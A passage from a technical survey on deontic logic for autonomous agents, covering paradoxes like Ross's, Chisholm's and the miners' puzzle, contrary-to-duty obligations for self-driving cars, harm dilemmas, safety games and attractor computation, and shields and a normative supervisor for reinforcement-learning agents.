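6. O¬*x* ∧ O¬*y*, from 5 by RM. By D, this contradicts 4.

Line 4 follows by propositional logic alone, so no change to the axioms for O can prevent the inference. The problem is in lines 2 and 3, which make the duty depend on where the miners are instead of on what the rescuers know. Rejecting line 5 instead would give the rescuers a duty to block whichever shaft the miners are in, which they cannot follow because they do not know where the miners are. An investigator who learned afterwards that the miners had been in A would also have to criticise the rescuers for blocking neither shaft, even though they saved nine lives.

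Some of the tests for responsibility also handle this case poorly. If the harm is "at least one miner dies", blocking neither shaft makes it certain, while blocking A or B gives an even chance of avoiding it. Gladyshev and colleagues' definition of failing to minimise a risk therefore applies to the cautious rescuers, who block neither. If the harm is "more than one miner dies", the definition applies instead to rescuers who block A or B, because blocking neither shaft guarantees that no more than one miner dies. Horty's dominance theory gives no guidance, since none of the three actions is at least as good as another in both columns.

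Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, presents a logic that derives the intuitive verdict. Each possible world has a number for how desirable it is, which in this case is the number of survivors. For each action, we take the worlds that might result as far as the agent knows and average their values. The formula O<sub>i</sub>(α | φ), "agent *i* ought to do α under condition φ", is true if and only if:

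- *i* can do α, and φ is true afterwards.
- No other action available to *i* has a higher average value than α.

Blocking A or blocking B saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Reasoning by cases no longer works, because these averages are the same wherever the miners are. If the rescuers learn that the miners are in A, blocking A saves ten, blocking B saves none and blocking neither saves nine, so they ought to block A. Cignarale treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely and leaves other probabilities to future work. They are easy to add in the miners example, where blocking A saves more than nine miners on average only if the chance that the miners are in A is above 90%.

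In another example from the paper, Alice, who works in a hospital, must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but does nothing for patients with a certain allergy. The second works for 40% of patients, allergic or not. Alice does not know that her patient is allergic, so the expected values are 50 for the first drug and 40 for the second, and she ought to give the first, which will fail. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy, and if she tells Alice, the values change to 0 and 40. The logic can therefore express Bethany's duty to inform Alice without implying that Alice was wrong to make a choice that was reasonable on her information.

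The logic has two weaknesses. The condition φ does not affect the averages, so "block A, given that the miners are in A" is false until the rescuers learn where the miners are. This makes φ a poor translation of an ordinary "if". Cignarale claims to prove the system sound and complete, but one printed axiom needs correcting. It makes O<sub>i</sub>(α | ¬φ) true whenever *i* can do α and O<sub>i</sub>(α | φ) is false. The rescuers can block A and have no duty to, so the axiom implies that they ought to block A under a logically impossible condition, but the definition makes that formula false.

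### Weaker rules

The most direct repair for Ross, the Good Samaritan and Åqvist is to give up RM. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* splits SDL into smaller axioms, which makes the cost easier to see. Two of them matter here:

- **N:** O⊤, where ⊤ is any tautology.
- **M:** O(*p* ∧ *q*) → (O*p* ∧ O*q*)

Von Wright's original 1951 system did not make tautologies obligatory, but dropping N from SDL achieves little by itself. RM still follows from M and the rule that logically equivalent sentences are equally obligatory. If *p* implies *q*, then *p* is equivalent to *p* ∧ *q*, so O*p* implies O(*p* ∧ *q*), which by M implies O*q*. Since every sentence implies every tautology, a single obligation of any kind makes all tautologies obligatory again.

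Dropping M removes RM, but it also removes useful inferences. If a driver ought to stop and call an ambulance, it no longer follows that the driver ought to stop. K fails too, so we can no longer use it to derive a car's duty to brake from its duty not to hit a pedestrian. We get only the joint duty to brake and not hit the pedestrian.

An engineer can compensate by listing "stop" and "call an ambulance" as separate duties. Someone then has to decide which parts of each rule are duties and which describe the circumstances, as the robbery does in the Good Samaritan paradox. This may be better than automatic inference for a short list of safety rules, but it would take a lot of work for a traffic code.

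### Strong permission

Free choice requires a different repair. Shi's strong permission to ensure *p* covers every action that guarantees *p*. Any action that guarantees passing on the left also guarantees passing on the left or the right, so strong permission for "left or right" implies strong permission for each. This avoids the collapse that followed from adding the free choice axiom to SDL, because strong permission for *p* does not imply strong permission for *p* ∨ *q*.

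However, strong permission permits too much in a different way. Permission to pass on the left covers passing on the left at 100 mph unless the rule excludes it, so every strong permission must include its exceptions. The same problem arises if we give up RM and keep the free-choice axiom. Since *p* is equivalent to (*p* ∧ *q*) ∨ (*p* ∧ ¬*q*), permission for *p* then implies permission for *p* ∧ *q*, whatever *q* is.

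Strong permission also has to be recorded separately, because it is more than the absence of a prohibition. In SDL everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so the logic cannot represent a gap in the rules, such as an action the authorities have not ruled on. A system with explicit permissions can distinguish that action from one they have approved.

### Default rules

Default reasoning lets a rule apply unless something blocks it. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) takes an example from Plato's *Republic*. People ought to return what they have borrowed, but not if it is a weapon and its owner has gone mad. A default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. If we can prove the prerequisite and cannot disprove any of the justifications, we may draw the conclusion. Learning that the owner has gone mad disproves a justification,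 so the duty to return the weapon no longer applies.

Default rules suit conflicts in which one duty overrides another. For example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for lunch but has to rush a choking child to hospital. Standard deontic logic has no way to let the child's emergency override the promise, while a default rule can list such emergencies as exceptions.

The paradoxes that depend on RM can still arise with default rules. In the default theories that Piazza and Sabatini start from, everything that follows from the conclusions in classical logic is also a conclusion. A default with the conclusion "Jones mails the letter" therefore also yields "Jones mails the letter or burns it".

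The more serious problem is that defaults may support several incompatible sets of conclusions. In one of Piazza and Sabatini's examples, three default rules give three such sets, one for each rule. They adopt a credulous approach, which accepts a conclusion if it belongs to at least one set, because a more sceptical approach would reject too many workable obligations. A car whose rules support braking in one set and swerving in another still needs a way to choose between them.

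### Obligations as constraints

In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) claim that their method resolves the paradoxes "simply and elegantly". In answer set programming (ASP), a programmer writes rules and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them. Each set represents a possible world. A constraint is a rule that can only exclude worlds, not add facts to them.

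Gupta and colleagues translate O*p* into a constraint that excludes every world in which the program cannot establish *p*. When an obligation may lapse, they add the circumstances that cancel it. In their main example, John ought to return a borrowed car by noon, but the deadline does not apply if he falls ill. The programs run on an existing solver, which also prints the reasons for each result. This is a practical advantage over most deontic logics, though the programmer has to anticipate the exceptions.

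The Good Samaritan paradox is a fair test of the larger claim. Gupta and colleagues translate O(rob ∧ help) into two constraints. The first excludes every world in which Smith is not robbed, and the second excludes every world in which Jones does not help him. They conclude that the paradox has disappeared because no remaining world contains a robbery without help. But every remaining world contains a robbery. The first constraint is exactly how they would translate "there ought to be a robbery", so the program still contains the absurd obligation.

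This is unsurprising, because they prove that the encoding satisfies K and necessitation. Together these imply RM, which is enough to derive the paradox.

They also offer an alternative translation, which excludes only worlds where Smith is robbed and Jones does not help. This avoids the paradox, but the corresponding formula in SDL, O(*r* → *h*), also avoids it because it does not imply O*r*, so the improvement comes from changing the premise rather than from the programming method.

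The encoding also has trouble with Ross's paradox. In their program, mailing the letter leads to both posting it and burning it, although the premise joins them with "or". They respond that nobody would have a reason to include the rule about burning, so Ross's paradox is not really a paradox. Their translation of permission is stranger, because it excludes every world in which the permitted thing is definitely false. A car with permission to overtake therefore has no acceptable world in which it definitely stays in its lane.

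### Whether the paradoxes matter in practice

One reason to treat the paradoxes as artefacts is that few engineers seem to have used the logic that produces them. In *Introduction*, a survey from the late 1990s, McNamara and Prakken found very few applications of deontic logic in AI and law, most of them theoretical. They suggested that many legal concepts, such as negligence, are not purely about obligation, and that researchers often preferred ordinary logical tools that were easier to compute with. Their survey is too old to show what engineers use now. Gupta and colleagues add that people handle the paradoxes easily, so a good formalism should do the same without complicated machinery.

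McNamara and Prakken describe computer scientists who used deontic logic to specify what a fault-tolerant system should do after a failure. Others used it for database rules that users can break, such as a library's three-week loan limit. These applications need to represent both what ought to happen and what does happen, and SDL is the standard place to start. Piazza and Sabatini cite the Good Samaritan paradox among the limitations that motivate their system. Philosophers of language are also still interested in such problems. *Deontic Modal Expressions* (2025), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, lists Ross's paradox and the miners problem among its keywords.

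A program that only checks planned actions against a fixed list of duties never derives that someone ought to burn a letter or rob Smith. The paradoxes that depend on RM become dangerous when a program derives new duties and then acts on them or reports them separately from the original ones.

Free choice and the miners' puzzle are harder to dismiss because both can arise in software that contains no deontic logic. Any rule based on "you may give A or B" has to specify whether the nurse may choose between them. An emergency system with the rules "if the miners are in A, block A" and "if the miners are in B, block B" contains the error in the miners' puzzle.

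## Duties when harm can no longer be avoided

A rule against hitting pedestrians gives a car no guidance once it has hit one. The car should then stop and call an ambulance, but standard deontic logic (SDL) derives duties from ideal worlds, where nobody has been hit. Safety rules therefore also need contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when an agent has broken its original duty or can no longer fulfil it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives everyday examples, such as paying a fine for a late library book and apologising to a friend one has hurt.

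### Four sentences about a collision

Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that SDL cannot represent such duties. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. A collision can have the same structure:

1. The car ought not to hit the pedestrian.
2. It ought to be that if the car does not hit her, it does not call an ambulance.
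3. If the car hits her, it ought to call an ambulance.
4. The car hits her.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let *h* mean "the car hits the pedestrian" and *c* mean "the car calls an ambulance". The most direct translation into SDL is:

1. O¬*h*
2. O(¬*h* → ¬*c*)
3. *h* → O*c*
4. *h*

A contradiction follows in four steps:

5. O¬*h* → O¬*c*, from 2 by K.
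6. O¬*c*, from 1 and 5.
7. O*c*, from 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬*c*, from 7 by D. This contradicts 6.

O covers the whole conditional in line 2 but only its second half in line 3. Making O cover the same part in both lines removes the contradiction, but one sentence then follows from another.

Suppose we rewrite line 3 as O(*h* → *c*). The new line follows from line 1 by RM, because ¬*h* logically implies *h* → *c*. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if the car hits her, it drives away. Line 6 still holds, so the car ought not to call an ambulance even though it has just hit someone.

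If we instead rewrite line 2 as ¬*h* → O¬*c*, it follows from line 4, because an ordinary "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, and the car did hit her. This version does give the car a duty to call, but line 2 is no longer a real rule, since "If the car does not hit her, it ought to catch fire" is true for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists now agree almost universally that an ordinary "if" combined with an operator like O cannot represent sentences like the third.

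### Hitting slowly

Forrester published a related paradox in 1984. John Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. He kills her. For the car, the second rule becomes "if you hit, hit slowly". Let *s* mean "the car hits the pedestrian slowly":

1. O¬*h*
2. *h* → O*s*
3. *h*
4. O*s*, from 2 and 3.
5. O*h*, from 4 by RM, because hitting her slowly implies hitting her.
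6. ¬O¬*h*, from 5 by D. This contradicts 1.

Line 5 would be absurd even without the contradiction. Moving the O again makes the second rule redundant, since O¬*h* already implies O(*h* → *s*). O¬*h* also implies the rule that if the car hits her, it ought to hit her fast.

A simple rewording sometimes avoids the problem. If the second rule requires the car to be moving at under 10 mph, the duty no longer implies a collision, and line 5 does not follow. But the rewording doesn't work for a rule such as "if you hit her, hit her with the padded bumper", where the required act is itself a way of hitting her. Waymo appealed to a similar rule, a duty to hit slowly, when it defended its car in Santa Monica by saying that it hit the girl more slowly than a human driver would have.

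### Conditional obligation

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the proposed solutions into five groups. One well-developed approach replaces O with a conditional operator, called dyadic because it takes two sentences. O(*c*/*h*) means that *c* is obligatory given *h*. Bengt Hansson gave a theory of this operator in 1969, and Åqvist developed it into three systems, E, F and G.

The semantics ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. O(*c*/*h*) is true if *c* is true in all the best worlds where *h* is true. An unconditional duty, O*c*, depends on the best worlds of all. For the collision, we can rank four worlds:

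| Rank | Hit? | Ambulance? |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (best)** | no | no |
| **2** | no | yes |
| **3** | yes | yes |
| **4 (worst)** | yes | no |

The best world contains no collision, so O¬*h* is true. The best world without a collision contains no call, so O(¬*c*/¬*h*) is true. The better of the two worlds with a collision contains a call, so O(*c*/*h*) is true. All three are compatible with *h*. They are also independent of one another. For example, swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes O(*c*/*h*) false and leaves the other two true.

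The slow collision works the same way. If we rank no collision above a slow one and a slow one above a fast one, then O¬*h* and O(*s*/*h*) are both true, and O*h* is false. The systems do imply O(*h*/*h*), that given a collision there ought to be one. This is odd but harmless, because it does not give the car an unconditional duty to hit anybody.

The theory falls short when a car has hit someone and must now decide what to do. Even when *h* is true, O*c* does not follow from O(*c*/*h*), because O*c* still depends on the best worlds, which contain no collision, and the unconditional duty is still O¬*c*. In *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent examine this problem with a case from European data protection law that has the same structure as Chisholm's. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it does, its contract requires it to keep the data,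 but if it processes the data unlawfully, it must erase them, and it has processed some unlawfully.

In Åqvist's systems, O*c* follows from O(*c*/*h*) if *h* is settled (□*h*). But O¬*c* also follows from O¬*h* and O(¬*c*/¬*h*). Adding □*h* to the collision rules therefore makes both calling and not calling obligatory. This is a contradiction in F and G. It is consistent in E, but every unconditional obligation then follows, including a duty to drive away. One response is to delete O¬*h* once the collision is settled, which requires a procedure for updating the rules as events unfold.

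Ciabattoni and colleagues avoid deleting anything by defining a second kind of "ought", which depends on the facts. The car ought to call in this sense if:

- it ought to call given a collision;
- there was a collision, but there might not have been;
- given a collision, it is possible both to call and not to call.

To work out what an agent should do now, the method then leaves out anything the known facts already settle and any duty that a more specific permission overrides. Before the collision, the car ought not to hit her and ought not to call. After the collision, its only remaining duty is to call. The method can also list the rules and facts that produce a duty, so an operator can check why the car called.

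The method can still produce conflicting duties. Suppose a driver ought to stay at the scene given a collision, and ought to leave it given a fire. If there is both a collision and a fire, and no rule covers the combination, the method makes both staying and leaving obligatory. The ranking also ignores what an agent can do. If some collisions injure nobody, the best worlds with a collision are ones where nobody is injured, so given a collision the pedestrian ought to be unhurt, whether or not the car can do anything about it.

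### Obligations with a time

Another solution assigns every obligation a time. *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (Thomason, 1981) bases the theory of obligation on a logic of time. In a simple version, O<sub>t</sub>φ is true if φ is true in all the best futures still open at time *t*.

At time 1 the car can still stop. In the best open future it neither hits the pedestrian nor calls an ambulance, so O<sub>1</sub>¬*h* and O<sub>1</sub>¬*c* are both true. At time 2 it has hit her, so every open future includes the collision. The best of these includes a call, so O<sub>2</sub>*c* is true, which gives the instruction that conditional obligation failed to provide. O<sub>1</sub>¬*c* and O<sub>2</sub>*c* do not conflict, because D only excludes conflicting obligations at the same time.

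While braking can no longer prevent the collision but can still reduce its speed, the car has a duty to hit her slowly. RM still implies that the car ought to hit her, because on this theory everything already settled is obligatory. This result no longer contradicts anything, since the duty not to hit her has lapsed, but it is odd. Van Berkel and Lyon avoid it by restricting duties to what can still fail to happen.

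This approach fails when the agent could still comply but isn't going to. Chisholm's Jones would have to tell his neighbours he is coming before he sets out. He has decided not to go, but he could change his mind, so in the best open future he tells them and goes. The approach therefore implies that he ought to tell them, although he isn't going. Forrester's murderer can refrain until the moment he strikes, so he may never have a duty to be gentle. The same problem arises for a car whose brakes work but whose software isn't going to use them. If sounding the horn is useful only when the car fails to brake, the approach implies no duty to sound it.

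Conditional duties can cover these cases, because among the open futures in which the car hits her, the best may be those in which it sounds the horn. *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox* (2018) combines temporal operators with operators for conditional duty. But combining them again raises the question of when a conditional duty becomes unconditional.

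### Inability that the agent brought about

If ought implies can, an agent might escape a duty by making itself unable to fulfil it. For example, if obligations are indexed to time, a debtor who has gambled away his money no longer has a duty to pay tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in Anderson's reduction, it is even a contradiction to say that he owes the money and cannot pay it.

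The same excuse applies to a car that approaches a school too fast to stop. Once the collision becomes unavoidable, O<sub>t</sub>¬*h* is false, so a log that records only the duties in force at each moment would show no breach at impact.

Thomason's distinction between deliberating about open options and judging by past ones rules out this excuse without giving up "ought implies can". A car deliberates at time *t* with O<sub>t</sub>, while an investigator judges it with O<sub>t′</sub>, where *t′* is earlier. The car broke its duty if O<sub>t′</sub>¬*h* was true and it then hit the pedestrian. The debtor also broke his duty if we judge from this afternoon, when he still had the money. As with preventability, the verdict should include the time from which the judgement is made.

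Both contexts are needed after a crash. The car must plan its next move from its current situation, since it can no longer avoid the collision. The investigator must consider what the car could have done earlier, because otherwise any agent could escape criticism by acting recklessly early enough to make the harm unavoidable.

Judging the collision this way does not show that the car had a duty to approach slowly. If futures are ranked, the car has that duty only if it approaches slowly in all the best ones. But a fast approach does no harm if no child steps into the road, so the car may approach fast in some of the best futures. Horty's dominance theory does yield the duty if harm is all that counts and only a slow approach guarantees safety.

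### When every option causes harm

An agent may also face a choice between harms through no fault of its own. Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, define an operator for such choices. The formula [C: φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>n</sub>] means that coalition C faces a dilemma between the listed statements. It is true if two conditions hold:

1. Each joint action open to C guarantees at least one particular statement on the list.
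2. No shorter list made from the same statements meets the first condition.

The second condition keeps irrelevant alternatives off the list. A choice between tea and coffee can satisfy the definition, because the statements need not describe anything bad. For a harm dilemma, every statement on the list must describe a harm.

In Naumov and Yew's simplest example, turning left kills Alice and turning right kills Bob. An agent with only these two actions faces a dilemma between the two deaths. Suppose we add a third action, after which either Alice or Bob dies, but the agent does not determine which. This action guarantees neither death in particular, so by the definition there is no longer a dilemma. The blameworthiness operator B gives the same results with or without the third action. If Alice dies, the agent is blamable for her death, because turning right would have saved her, but not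 for the fact that one of the two died. Naumov and Yew use this to show that the dilemma operator cannot be defined in terms of blameworthiness.

The third action does not make the situation less harmful, since somebody still dies. We can express that a death is unavoidable by putting the single statement "Alice or Bob dies" on the list. The resulting formula is true with or without the third action.

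A larger example involves four pedestrians stranded on a highway and two self-driving cars, *a* and *b*, that cannot stop in time. Each car can pull left, continue straight or pull right into a bus. The table shows whose deaths result (for the buses, only some of the passengers die):

| | *b* pulls left | *b* goes straight | *b* pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* pulls left** | pedestrians | both cars | car *b* and bus *d* |
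| ***a* goes straight** | both cars | pedestrians | car *b* and bus *d* |
| ***a* pulls right** | car *a* and bus *c* | car *a* and bus *c* | both cars and both buses |

If car *a* pulls right, it is certain to kill its own passengers and some of those in bus *c*. If it doesn't, one of three other outcomes is certain: the pedestrians die, the people in both cars die, or the people in car *b* and some of those in bus *d* die.

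Naumov and Yew also give each action a cost and each agent a limit on the cost it will accept. They illustrate this with a policy of saving the people inside the car first, which a Mercedes-Benz manager described in 2016 and the company later retracted. Here the cost of an action is the number of people inside the car that it is guaranteed to kill, beyond any unavoidable deaths, and the limit is zero. Car *a* may then no longer pull right. It has only one statement left on its list, so it no longer faces a dilemma in the ordinary sense.

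The policy removes the dilemma by excluding the only action with which car *a* can guarantee that the pedestrians live. It also protects the passengers less than it seems to, because it rules out only actions that guarantee their deaths. Car *a* may still pull left, which kills the passengers if car *b* goes straight.

### Logics that permit conflicting duties

Naumov and Yew describe an agent's choices without saying what it ought to do. If each harm on the list is forbidden, the duties conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "obligations dilemma" for conflicts in which neither duty overrides the other. Someone who has promised Jones to meet him and promised Smith not to meet Jones may face such a dilemma. In standard deontic logic (SDL), this conflict is no different from a single impossible duty, since O*p* ∧ O¬*p* is equivalent to an obligation to bring about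 a contradiction.

A logic that permits such conflicts therefore cannot let us combine any two duties into one. Combining only consistent duties is not enough either. Suppose a car ought to brake for a pedestrian, O*b*, and ought not to brake because of a lorry close behind, O¬*b*. Let *f* mean "the car mounts the pavement":

1. O(*b* ∨ *f*), from O*b* by RM.
2. O(¬*b* ∧ *f*), by combining 1 with O¬*b*. The two are consistent, because the car can mount the pavement without braking.
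3. O*f*, from 2 by RM.

Since *f* could be anything, the conflict implies that anything possible without braking is obligatory. Van der Torre and Tan prevent this by requiring that we combine consistent duties before deriving weaker ones from the results. The derivation fails under this rule because line 1 weakens a duty before line 2 combines it with another.

| Logic | Result of O*b* and O¬*b* |
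|---|---|
| **SDL** | contradiction |
| **Åqvist's F and G** | contradiction |
| **Åqvist's E** | consistent, but everything is obligatory |
| **van der Torre and Tan** | both duties remain, and O*f* does not follow |

A logic that excludes conflicts can still be used for harm dilemmas if we can rank the harms. The agent then has a conditional duty to choose the least harmful option when some harm is unavoidable. If Alice's death and Bob's are equally bad, either choice is permissible and neither is obligatory, so there is no contradiction. The disadvantage is that the agent counts as having done everything it should. A logic that permits conflicts still records a broken duty, which could be the basis for an apology or compensation, but it doesn't show which duty the agent should break.

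### Duties in a planning system

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing actions and their effects, in which a situation is a history of actions from some starting point. Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (2020) uses it to apply conditional duties to actions and short sequences of them. Their rules have the form "if the agent is committed to doing this, it ought to do that". They give the example of a household robot that should not touch an antique vase but, if it has to move the vase, should do so gently.

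Sorting the rules into levels gives each action a rank. Level 0 contains every rule. A rule also belongs to the next level if meeting its condition always breaks a rule in the current one. For example, "If you hit, hit slowly" moves to level 1 because any hit breaks the rule against hitting. An action's rank is the number of the first level whose rules it fully complies with. Not hitting therefore has rank 0, hitting slowly 1 and hitting fast 2. Similarly, in Forrester's example, not murdering has rank 0, murdering gently 1 and any other murder 2.

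In Claßen and Delgrande's system, a duty to hit slowly also does not imply a duty to hit, because they do not use RM. A duty has to cover all the best ways of doing something and nothing else. They add up the ranks over a whole history, so later good conduct never cancels an earlier violation. An agent that has done wrong can still choose the least bad way to continue. They also show how to translate many such rules into a running score that an ordinary planning program can minimise.

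The ranks can be too crude. In one version of Chisholm's example, the procedure gives rank 1 both to an agent that helps its neighbours without telling them first and to one that neither tells nor helps. In the collision example, it gives rank 1 both to hitting the pedestrian and calling an ambulance, and to not hitting her and calling one needlessly, although any designer would want the collision to rank as worse. The two get the same rank because each breaks one rule in the first level and complies with the second level, and only the number of the level counts.

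Exceptions cause a similar problem. Suppose the rules are that one should not eat with one's hands, but that one should when eating pizza. The system then derives that one generally ought not to eat pizza. Claßen and Delgrande attribute this to their ranking method, which they borrowed from reasoning about what is normal.

Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, study how actions create and end duties. In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it again. Locking it fulfils that duty and creates another, to notify the manager, which ends when the agent does so. They state three properties:

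- **Creation:** an action that produces a duty puts it in force in the next situation.
- **Stoppage:** an action that makes the required thing true ends the duty.
- **Persistence:** any other action leaves the duty in force.

In the collision example, hitting the pedestrian would create a duty to call an ambulance, and the driver would still have that duty after driving away. The debtor's duty to pay would also persist if he gambled away the money, because he still would not have paid.

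However, Kalala and colleagues deliberately drop the ranking of situations used in earlier work in this line, and define a duty as whatever is true in all the ideal alternatives to a situation. RM therefore holds again, and a duty to hit slowly implies a duty to hit. Their axiom for ending a duty also needs correcting. Once the agent has fulfilled the duty, the axiom allows only ideal alternatives in which the required thing is false, so by their definition of duty, a car that has just called an ambulance ought not to have called one.

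## Computing avoidability and enforcing it in an agent

An agent with a duty to avoid a harm needs to know, before each move, whether the harm is still avoidable. In a game with a few moves we can read the answer off a table or a tree. A robot or a medical system passes through thousands of situations and may return to some of them, so it needs an algorithm that works on a graph.

### Safety games

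A **safety game** is a graph in which each state belongs to one of two players, the agent or the environment. The environment represents everything outside the agent, including other people and chance. The player who owns the current state chooses the next one. Some states are bad, and the agent wins if play never enters one. A guarantee that the agent will win must hold whatever the environment chooses, even if the environment isn't hostile.

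Suppose a medical system has to prescribe one of two drugs. Drug 1 always causes an allergic reaction, which may be mild or severe. Drug 2 causes a mild reaction or none. An antidote exists, but it works only on mild reactions.

| State | Who moves | Situation | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | system | chooses a drug | E1 (drug 1) or E2 (drug 2) |
| **A2** | system | mild reaction | E3 (no antidote) or Safe (antidote) |
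| **A3** | system | severe reaction | E3 |
| **E1** | environment | patient takes drug 1 | A2 or A3 |
| **E2** | environment | patient takes drug 2 | A2 or Safe |
| **E3** | environment | untreated reaction | Bad (death) or Safe (recovery) |

Once play reaches Bad or Safe, it stays there.

The **attractor** is the set of states from which the agent can no longer guarantee staying out of the bad states. To compute it:

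1. Start with the bad states.
2. Add every agent state whose every move leads into the set, and every environment state with at least one move into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

| Round | State added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | E3 | an untreated patient may die |
| **2** | A3 | the only move is to E3 |
| **3** | E1 | the reaction may be severe |
| **4** | none | A1 has a move to E2, A2 has a move to Safe, and E2 leads only to A2 or Safe |

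The attractor is therefore Bad, E3, A3 and E1. From any state outside it, the system can stay outside forever, because it always has a move that avoids the attractor and the environment has no move that leads in. The winning strategy here is to prescribe drug 2 and treat any mild reaction with the antidote. From a state inside the attractor, the environment can force a death in at most n moves, where n is the round in which that state joined.

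In the play A1, E1, A3, E3, Bad, the harm was avoidable at A1 but not at A3, so the patient's death was preventable by the system from A1. The system gave up its guarantee of avoiding harm when it prescribed drug 1, before anyone knew how severe the reaction would be. If the reaction had been mild, play would have gone to A2, which is outside the attractor, and the harm would have been avoidable again.

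Only the agent can move play into the attractor from outside, because any environment state with a move into the attractor is already part of it. So if a harm was ever avoidable and then happened, the log contains the move by which the agent last gave up a guarantee of avoiding it. An investigator can find that move automatically.

The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the graph because it processes each move once. For each agent state, it counts the moves that still lead outside the set, lowers the count when the destination of one of those moves joins the set, and adds the state when the count reaches zero. To test a coalition, we give the agent all the states where a member moves. With *n* agents there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 coalitions to test, and as *n* grows, this number soon affects the total running time more than the size of the graph does.

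### Alternating-time temporal logic

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in 1997 to express what coalitions can achieve over time. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩□φ means that coalition C has a strategy which guarantees that φ is true from now on, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩◇φ means that C can guarantee that φ is true sooner or later. (Here □ and ◇ range over moments in a play, not over possible worlds.) If *h* is the harm, then:

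- *h* is avoidable for agent *a* at a state if ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□¬*h* is true there.
- *h* was preventable by *a* on a play if *h* happened and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩□¬*h* was true at an earlier state.

In the drug example, ⟨⟨system⟩⟩□¬*h* is true at exactly the states outside the attractor. One ATL formula can also contain another. In Montana's clemency procedure, the board could give the governor the power to free a prisoner, which we can write as ⟨⟨board⟩⟩◇⟨⟨governor⟩⟩◇*f*, where *f* means the prisoner goes free.

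The models of ATL are concurrent game structures, in which all the agents choose at once and their joint choice determines the next state. Kerkhove and colleagues build games of this kind from causal models. Their example, a car with an obstacle detector and a driving assistant, has 13 states: one at the start, four after the driver and the detector have acted, and eight after the assistant has acted.

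If every agent can see the whole state, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. But models can be enormous, since ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions in every state.

Imperfect information makes the problem harder even in small models. An agent's strategy has to prescribe the same action in states she cannot tell apart, and the attractor algorithm does not enforce this. It would count a collision as avoidable for the driver who did not know the truck's speed, because there is a safe action at each speed. For a single agent, we can fix this by running the algorithm on a new graph whose nodes are the sets of states the agent considers possible. A graph with 20 states can then grow to about a million nodes.

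| What the agents see and remember | Cost of checking whether they can avoid a harm |
|---|---|
| **The whole state** | proportional to the size of the model |
| **Part of the state, without memory** | NP-complete: a proposed strategy is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly |
| **Part of the state, one agent with full memory** | exponential in the worst case |
| **Part of the state, several agents who see different things and have full memory** | undecidable: no algorithm can answer every case |

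The result in the last row depends on games of unlimited length, but investigators usually examine a fixed stretch of time. The number of strategies is then finite, so a computer can in principle try them all.

### Shields

Many autonomous agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually forms a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Penalties for harm lower the reward for harmful actions, but they do not guarantee that the agent will avoid them.

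A shield provides the guarantee from outside the policy by blocking every move into the attractor. In the drug example, it blocks drug 1 at A1 and withholding the antidote at A2, and the policy chooses freely among the remaining moves. Blocking moves at A3 would not help, but a shielded system that starts at A1 never reaches A3. The shield blocks only moves that would give up the guarantee, so it is no more restrictive than necessary.

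*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) points out that designers usually specify safe behaviour in a temporal logic and compute the shield before the agent starts work, so they must compute a new shield whenever the rules change. The logic also cannot properly express contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply after a violation.

A third difficulty is that a strict shield must guard against every possible worst case, however unlikely. An oncoming car can always cross the centre line, so almost every state in which a self-driving car is on the road belongs to the attractor, and a strict shield would keep the car off the road. Probabilistic shields relax the guarantee and block only actions whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

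### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues instead propose a normative supervisor, which checks the agent's options against a list of rules before every move. They first described it in a shorter paper, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The supervisor translates the current situation into logical facts and passes them, with the rules, to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions. It then removes the forbidden actions, and the policy picks the best remaining action.

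If every action breaks a rule, the supervisor looks for the least bad one. It supposes that each action in turn is obligatory, counts the rules that would then be applied and those that would be defeated, and subtracts the second number from the first. It passes the highest-scoring actions to the policy. This gives the agent guidance inside the attractor, where a shield provides none. But the score gives every rule equal weight, so it might rank hitting a pedestrian, which breaks one rule, above crossing a solid line and mounting an empty pavement, which breaks two.

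Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that wander at random. The player gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for each step. Touching a ghost normally ends the game, but eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts scared for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts, and the "vegetarian" rule forbids eating only the blue one.

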